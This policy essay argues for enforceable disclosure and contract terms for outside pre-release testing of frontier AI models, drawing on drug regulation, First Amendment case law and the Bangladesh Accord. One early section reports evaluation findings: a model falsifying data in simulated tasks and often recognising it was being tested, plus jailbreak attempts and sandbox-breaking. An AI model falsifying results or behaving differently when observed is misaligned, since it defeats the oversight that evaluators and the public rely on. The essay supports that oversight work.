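A large fine does more than a duty to disclose when testing would have delayed the launch, because a developer that stands to save $19 million by avoiding the delay might well accept a short, embarrassing disclosure. Disclosure and penalties can also work together, because a developer that lies in its disclosure gives the FTC, state attorneys general and investors a specific false statement to act on.

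### What developers disclose now

Developers already publish some information about outside audits, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that this reporting varies a good deal between developers, and even between reports from the same one. Developers often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

Two system cards published in the same week of September 2026 contain some of the better examples. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the general section on external testing names nobody and gives no dates. A later section is much more precise. It reproduces an account by METR, which says it could use the model for 10 business days and see its reasoning. METR called its assessment preliminary. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview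 with a staff member, and added a few tests of its own. It also used a source it could not disclose, and it warned that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic met the thresholds in its own policies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had a near-final version of the model for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while an earlier OpenAI model had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it was set to think. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, and a reader who saw only the 17 in 10,000 figure would have got a very different impression.

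Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes outside testing without saying how long it lasted. In one case, four private firms tried to get past Astra's safeguards, and none found a method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Readers can't tell how rigorous that test was, because OpenAI doesn't name the firms in that passage or say how long they had.

| Outside tester | Model | Access described | Time given | Limits stated |
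|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mythos 5.1 | Use of the model with visible reasoning | 10 business days | Preliminary; one undisclosed source; didn't check Anthropic's thresholds |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Near-final version | 3 days, 2 with visible reasoning | Too little time; the model often suspected a test |
| AISI (tests of Astra's behaviour) | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated tasks | None | The model may act differently outside simulations; follow-up work unfinished |
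| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release versions with and without safeguards | None | One response's practical feasibility uncertain |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking tests without public internet access | None | None stated about access |
| Four unnamed firms | GPT-6 Astra | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked them | None | Only jailbreaks above a set severity counted |

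Neither developer reports in these passages how many days a tester had asked for, so three days may have been all that Apollo wanted or only a small part of it.

The version tested matters as much as the time of testing. Anthropic gave its next model, Mythos 5.2, to AISI, METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, before its release in November (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But METR tested an early version, not the one Anthropic released (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A customer who reads only that METR tested the model would probably assume that this was the released version.

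Google has disclosed less, and did not name its outside testers when it released Gemini 3 in late 2025. Mowshowitz argued that known testers should at least be able to confirm the basic facts at release. Under the current version of its safety framework, from April 2026, Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", according to Google DeepMind. A routine disclosure duty would have made Google name its testers on the day of release for both Gemini 3 and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro.

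Researchers have already drafted most of the questions a disclosure duty could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, covers how long the testers had to interpret their results before the model's release. The template in *EvalCards* (2025) has a row for third-party risk assessments. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers unreported evaluations, whether the tested version differed from the released one, when each audience received the results, and what legal or strategic limits affected publication. These standards are voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide something can ignore them.

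### The evidence from medicine

American drug law comes close to combining all three designs. Drug makers often promise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they will run more studies after it approves a drug. Under 21 U.S.C. § 356b, passed in 1997, a company must report each year on the progress of a promised study or explain why it hasn't done the study, and the FDA must publish the study's status and the company's reasons. If the company misses its deadline, the FDA must announce on its website that the study is incomplete and, if it finds the company's reasons unsatisfactory, say that too. For some drugs that it approved early, on limited evidence, the FDA can also make the company tell doctors which questions remain unanswered.

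The early results were poor. In September 2006, companies had not started 899 of the 1,259 promised drug studies still open, or 71%. Yet the FDA classed only 31 as delayed, because a study that hadn't begun could count as "pending" until it fell behind its schedule. The health department's inspector general found the same year that about a third of the annual reports due were missing or contained no information on the promised studies. An AI developer could hide a delay in the same way by reporting that outside testing was "ongoing" at release, so the form should ask how many days of testing were completed.

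In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order some of these studies and to fine companies that didn't carry them out. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) examined 614 studies that the agency had requested or required for approvals in 2009 and 2010. More than five years later, just over half were complete and about a fifth had not started. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2006, which leave out studies that companies had already finished. Any improvement may also owe more to the new powers than to the publicity.

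Clinical trial reporting provides a more direct test of a duty to disclose. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of collecting the main data, with fines originally set at up to $10,000 a day. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them and at all for 63.8%, leaving about 1,500 unreported. Drug companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. At the time of the study, the government had not fined anyone.

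The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, over a kidney cancer trial. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful more and had collected no fines. But it had sent dozens of preliminary letters, and most of the recipients seem to have posted their results soon afterwards. So even light enforcement may work if sponsors believe someone is checking.

Evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were due on the EU register. The figure was 68% for companies and 11% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. They also published a ranking that named each sponsor, and in 2019 a British parliamentary committee raised the matter with universities and hospitals. Many British universities then cleared much of their backlog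 without being fined.

These campaigns worked partly because sponsors had to register their trials in advance, which let researchers list every missing result. Nothing comparable exists for outside evaluations of AI models. If a developer gives an evaluator 2 days of access and then doesn't mention the evaluator in the system card, readers won't notice. A routine disclosure duty should therefore cover every evaluator that had access or an agreement for it, whether or not it produced a result. A regulator could also ask developers to register these agreements confidentially, and check the register against the system card after each release.

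### Would developers write boilerplate?

Companies can meet a duty to disclose without giving useful information. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied how large British companies used "comply or explain", which lets them depart from the corporate governance code if they explain why, and found that many of those that departed gave stock explanations. An AI developer that broke a testing promise could similarly say only that it had "adjusted the testing schedule to reflect operational priorities."

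Numbers are much harder to turn into boilerplate than reasons, and Anthropic needed only one line to report METR's 10 business days. This is a good reason to prefer routine disclosure, which requires facts, over comply or explain, which requires reasons. Few ordinary customers will read either, but hospitals, banks, investors and journalists might. Researchers already compare system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared one of Anthropic's cards with earlier ones and others from OpenAI and Google to assess their transparency and how far outsiders could verify them.

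### Secrets, smaller promises and nervous evaluators

Developers have a fair security objection to publishing detailed results, since an account of how an evaluator got past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Under the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the developer leaves out sensitive details, gives them to an independent body such as AISI, and publishes that body's statement. Publishing the evaluator's name and the number of days it had reveals very little once the model is on sale. Tests in classified settings are harder to disclose, and the developer might have to report them only as "a government body, 14 days".

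A disclosure duty could also lead developers to promise less, as a duty to follow a published framework may. Comply or explain carries this risk if the standard is the developer's own promise, because a developer that promises nothing has nothing to explain. Routine disclosure largely avoids the problem, because a developer that gave evaluators 2 days has to report that whether it had promised 21 days or none. Dropping the promise would remove only one sentence from its statement.

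Evaluators might lose access if developers feared what they would have to publish. But a developer that invited no evaluators would have to report that no outsider had tested its model, which would usually look worse than a short test. The duty may even protect evaluators, because the developer would have to report when they had too little time. At present, an evaluator that wants readers to know this has to tell them itself and risk annoying the developer. Developers might still favour evaluators that ask for little, since granting 3 of 3 requested days looks better than granting 10 of 21. The form should therefore include how much time the evaluator considered enough, and the evaluator should be able to check the entry before publication.

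### Can American law compel the statement?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, so an American disclosure law could fail in court. The most helpful case for a state is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The US Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state can require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

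"The evaluator had 2 days" fits that description well because it is a fact about the developer's own product and corrects the impression most readers would get from "independently tested."

A state's disclosure rule can fail under the First Amendment, as California's did in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was probably unconstitutional because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The court also rejected a rule that unlicensed centres state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they were unlicensed, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the burden was heavy.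 A state that wants a testing disclosure should therefore first gather evidence that customers misread vague claims about outside testing, and then require only a few lines in the system card.

The hardest precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law made large social media companies report twice a year on how they defined and policed content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the lenient *Zauderer* test did not apply, because companies would have to reveal their opinions on contested political questions. It found the requirement probably unconstitutional, and in 2025 California agreed to stop enforcing it. An AI developer could argue that a system card isn't an advertisement either. But the number of days an evaluator had to test a model isn't an opinion, and social media companies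 still have to publish their terms of service under the rest of that law.

The wording of a disclosure duty could decide whether it survives a court challenge. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to let the SEC make manufacturers declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that fund war in the Congo. The judges thought the phrase forced companies to condemn themselves. By the same reasoning, a state probably could not make a developer call its model "inadequately tested", though it could make the developer report how many days the testing lasted. Requiring a developer to explain why it ended a test early is somewhat riskier legally, but the explanation is still closer to a fact about the developer's own conduct than to a political view.

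Corrective disclosure is the least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the government will already have proved that the developer misled people. The First Amendment also doesn't stop a developer from agreeing in a contract to publish the number of days.

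## How can a testing promise be written so that breaking it has consequences?

A contract that requires a developer to publish how long outsiders tested its model can also settle points that would otherwise go to a judge, such as what counts as a release and how much the developer owes for each missing day of testing. The agreement in the running example is clear about testing days and publication, but it doesn't help the evaluator once the developer has broken it. The evaluator needs early warning of a breach and a sum it can collect without proving its loss. Anthropic and OpenAI gave some evaluators much better terms in autumn 2026, but neither company seems to have announced a remedy for an evaluator it shuts out.

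### The best terms so far

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving embedded assessors from METR "employee-like access". The six assessors have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

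Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. By contrast, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements.

An evaluator with staff inside the company doesn't depend on the developer to tell it that a new model exists. It might also notice when the developer breaks promises to others. One purpose of embedding evaluators in a company, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), is to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". If Anthropic promised another evaluator 21 days and gave it 2, METR's team could notice and publish it. But Anthropic hasn't publicly promised METR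 a number of days with any particular model. Anthropic's newer evaluators also have weaker terms than METR does. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four evaluators don't cover whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so the evaluators probably wouldn't notice a broken testing promise. Apollo Research will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

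OpenAI also keeps more control. It chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It can request publication delays and redactions of confidential information, though it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

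In September, Sam Altman promised assessors employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, later recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's promise. "Nobody had a good answer," he said. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable answer about a pilot scheme, but the evaluators had to bargain because Altman's phrase didn't define the access, so they could cite it but not enforce it.

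Evaluators have published their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter that also asks for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An evaluator can turn down work that doesn't meet these conditions, but that doesn't help when a developer accepts them and then withholds the model.

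### What counts as a release, and as a day

The developer in the running example could claim that its launch was only a "preview". A definition closes off that argument:

> "Release" is the first time the developer lets anyone other than its own staff use the model, whatever it calls that version. Launches labelled "experimental" and launches to selected customers are releases, but giving the model to an evaluator for testing is not.

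Under this wording, Google would count as having released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Anthropic would count as having released Mythos 5.1 on the day the first American organisations got it.

The definition doesn't cover a developer's own use of a model, which may start long before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models over a fixed period that wasn't tied to any launch. A commenter on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* had suggested a simpler trigger, giving at least one person at METR access to a model as soon as ten people at the developer can use it. That would suit an evaluator worried about what a model might do inside the company, but the model may change a lot before release, so an evaluator interested in what customers get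 would still need time with the near-final version.

> Before release, the developer will give the evaluator 21 days of access to the version it then intends to release, with and without safeguards, up to the usage limits in the attached schedule. A day counts only if the access works and the evaluator has the records it needs to interpret its results. If the developer then changes the model in a way that could alter those results, it will give the evaluator access to the new version for at least 5 more days before release.

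METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why the number of days alone is a poor measure of access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The sentence about changed versions is needed because many outside tests use early checkpoints, as METR's test of Mythos 5.2 did. OpenAI has supported tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

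### Notice and time to repair

A strict count of days would be unfair without some allowance for accidents. The same forum commenter described how hard it was to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was overhauling its systems and both organisations kept changing their points of contact. A developer shouldn't owe money for every interruption, but it should have to report and fix each one quickly.

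> The developer will tell the evaluator the planned release date, in confidence, at least 35 days ahead, and any new date within 1 day of choosing it. If access fails, the developer will have 2 days to restore it after the evaluator gives notice. Days without access do not count towards the 21.

With this clause, the evaluator in the running example would know in advance that its access was due 21 days before launch. If it gave notice that day and the developer did nothing for 2 days, the evaluator would have 19 days left to get a decision.

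A developer may not want to reveal its launch date to anyone. But the evaluator will soon have the unreleased model, and the confidentiality terms that protect the model can also protect the date.

### Publishing a refusal

> From the day of release, the evaluator may publish how many days and what kind of access the developer promised, what it provided, and what reasons it gave. No confidentiality term covers these facts, and the developer may not redact them.

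Without this clause, a developer could treat the dates of access as confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent, and such terms are normal in business. The clause goes a little further than Apollo's right to reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm a fact. Evaluators can also follow METR, which stated in its Frontier Risk Report that, unless it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

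A right to publish is worth little if using it costs the evaluator the next model. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A longer agreement reduces that pressure:

> This agreement covers the next three models for which the developer publishes a system card. The developer may not reduce the evaluator's access because of anything the evaluator has truthfully published.

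The first sentence of this clause provides most of the protection, because an evaluator would struggle to prove that a developer cut its access out of revenge but can easily prove that it was owed 21 days with the next model and got none.

### Government orders

The White House's intervention over AISI in September 2026 is a good test for any exception to a testing promise. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, reports that the administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models, while Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes a request. An exception only for "orders" might put a developer in breach for complying with an informal White House request. But an exception for any request, with no duty to disclose the request, would let a developer break its promise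 and falsely claim that a government had asked it to.

> If a government orders or asks the developer to withhold the model, the developer may postpone access until the order or request ends. It will tell the evaluator within 1 day and will disclose the reason for the delay on release, unless the law forbids this. It will then provide the remaining days of access, even if it has already released the model.

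The last sentence would have mattered in October, when Washington reversed its policy about six weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out.

### How much can the agreement fix in advance?

The evaluator in the running example can probably recover its $60,000, but only after arguing about which of its tests it can reuse. A contract can avoid that argument by setting the sum in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages, if a judge will enforce the amount.

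In America, section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts allows a contract to set the damages for a breach in advance if the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty.

One of the Restatement's illustrations helps a developer that would have released the same model even after full testing. A builder agrees to finish a racetrack grandstand by a certain date and to pay $1,000 for each day of delay. It finishes ten days late, but the owner has no permit to open the track for another month. Because the delay certainly cost the owner nothing, the promise to pay is an unenforceable penalty. A developer could argue that 19 missing days of testing also did no harm.

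That argument is wrong because the loss that counts is the evaluator's. The racetrack owner lost nothing, while the evaluator lost its preparation and its report. The evaluator should still state this in the contract, because if the agreement describes the sum as compensation for the risk that a dangerous model reaches the public, there is nothing to compensate when the model is safe.

American courts also differ on whether to enforce a clause that fixes damages in advance when the breach causes no loss. In *Southwest Engineering v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court made a contractor pay fixed sums for finishing government facilities late, although both sides agreed that the delay had cost the government nothing. Under Section 1671 of California's Civil Code, judges consider what was reasonable when the parties signed, and in most commercial contracts the side attacking the clause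 must show that it was unreasonable. An evaluator should therefore ask for California law to govern the contract.

English law is more willing to enforce an agreed consequence for breaking a promise. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold control of his advertising group and then broken his promise not to compete with it. Under the contract, this cost him later instalments of the price worth tens of millions of dollars. The UK Supreme Court upheld the terms because the consequence was not "out of all proportion" to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In a case decided at the same time, it upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis, who had stayed almost an hour too long in a free car park. The parking company hadn't lost any money, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other shoppers. An evaluator's interest in testing a model before release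 could justify a fixed sum in the same way, even if the tests would have changed nothing.

In the running example, the $150,000 that the evaluator plans to spend on preparation is a reasonable starting point. Divided by 21 days, that is about $7,000 a day.

> If the developer provides fewer than 21 days of access before release, it will pay the evaluator $7,000 for each missing day. This amount is the parties' estimate of the evaluator's wasted preparation and the value of the report it cannot complete, both of which would be hard to prove. The developer owes the payment whether or not testing would have changed the model or its release date. Payment does not affect the evaluator's right to seek access or to publish what happened.

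The developer missed 19 days, so it would owe $133,000. It would object that this is more than twice the $60,000 the evaluator wasted. The evaluator would answer that nobody knew at signing how much work it could reuse, and that a report it was willing to spend $150,000 on also had value. I think that answer would satisfy a judge in California, but a cautious evaluator could ask for $3,000 a day, or $57,000 in all, which is close to its provable loss. A daily rate is also safer than a lump sum, because a judge may be suspicious of a clause that charges the same for losing one day as for losing all of them.

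The evaluator shouldn't ask for $1 million a day to match what the developer might gain from an earlier release. An American judge would almost certainly call that a penalty, and even under the English test it is far out of proportion to a non-profit's interest in one report. A valid fixed sum therefore won't stop a developer that stands to save $19 million by skipping the tests. Like the state penalties, it is more likely to deter a developer when the release date would be the same with or without the tests.

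The developer could also place the full $147,000 in escrow with a neutral third party before the evaluator starts to prepare. Each completed day of testing would return $7,000 to the developer. If testing stopped after 2 days, the developer would have $14,000 back and the evaluator would receive the remaining $133,000. The evaluator wouldn't have to seek payment from a much richer company, though the parties would still need someone to resolve disputes over how many days were completed.

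Some evaluators may not want the money. METR, for example, accepts access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its risk assessments. Such an evaluator could give the sum to a common fund that developers would pay into, like the one proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The agreement should still make the sum payable to the evaluator, because a judge may doubt that paying somebody else compensates the evaluator. The developer shouldn't be able to count the payment towards what it would have contributed to the fund anyway.

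### The Bangladesh Accord

The clothing industry has turned a voluntary safety pledge into one with consequences. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western brands had codes of conduct, and auditors had visited factories in the building without reporting that it was unsafe. Within weeks of the collapse, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

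No law required clothing brands to sign the 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, but those that did took on binding duties for five years. Independent engineers inspected their suppliers' factories and published the results. The brands had to require suppliers to make repairs by set deadlines, stop buying from those that refused, and negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. A steering committee of brands and unions had 21 days to decide any dispute. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

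In 2016 the two federations brought arbitrations against two brands, alleging that the brands hadn't made suppliers fix hazards on time or helped to make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration administered both cases. The brands objected, partly because the steering committee had never properly decided the disputes, but in September 2017 the arbitrators let the claims proceed. Both brands settled within months. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2 million towards repairs in more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The terms of the other settlement are confidential.

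The unions didn't have to claim that any of these factories had collapsed or would have. They relied on the missed deadlines, much as an evaluator would rely on the missing days. But the brands settled before the arbitrators ruled on the merits, so nobody knows how much an unrepaired but undamaged factory would have cost them. The arbitrators also kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers couldn't react. And a factory owner can still mend a fire door after the deadline, while nobody can provide pre-release access after the release. An evaluator therefore needs a faster and more public process:

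> A single arbitrator will decide any dispute about access within 5 days, using the agreement, the access logs and one written statement from each side. The developer will pay the arbitrator's fees in advance. The arbitrator may order the developer to provide access, and will publish the decision with the developer's name.

In the running example, the evaluator could start a case 19 days before launch and get a decision two weeks before launch. Standard procedures are slower and expensive. For example, an emergency arbitrator under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules normally has 15 days to decide, and the applicant pays $40,000, two-thirds of what the evaluator lost in the example.

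### Why would a developer sign?

Developers have some good reasons to refuse. They worry that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to a rival, and commercially sensitive information can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters reported that developers were considering having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A company in a fast-moving market may also not want fixed dates. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

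Gap and Walmart had similar objections to the Accord. They stayed out, citing its legal liability, and helped set up a rival scheme that they controlled. A developer can also avoid strict terms by choosing evaluators that ask for less. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and a consultancy with that much at stake may be less willing to start an arbitration than a non-profit that takes no payment. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they adopted the same minimum clauses and all refused to work without them.

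The Accord also shows how much pressure it can take to get companies to sign a binding agreement. An earlier version needed four companies to take effect, and only two had signed before Rana Plaza collapsed. Afterwards, several American universities began to require companies that made clothes with their logos to join, and some dropped JanSport, whose owner had refused. A hospital group or a university could similarly buy only from developers that have signed binding agreements with evaluators.

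Governments are larger customers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies at $1 for a year, so they want that business. But the White House's request to keep models from AISI suggests that it would want any testing condition to serve its own agencies. Britain has a stronger motive to require early access for AISI in its purchase contracts, which would bind developers, unlike its memoranda.

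Insurance is a slower route. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body, from the 1890s, and manufacturers sought its mark partly because insurers and building inspectors looked for it. Insurers are still wary of AI, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI. An insurer could offer to drop the exclusion for customers whose AI supplier guarantees outside testing, but none seems to have done so yet.

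Publicity has had the quickest effect. On 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports, though Anthropic said that this didn't describe all of its discussions. Ten days later, after the Hugging Face attack drew attention to the whole industry, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its four assessors in the same week that California sued it over what the state called a "loss of control". Evaluators probably have their best chance of getting a fixed sum and an arbitrator while developers are under such pressure.
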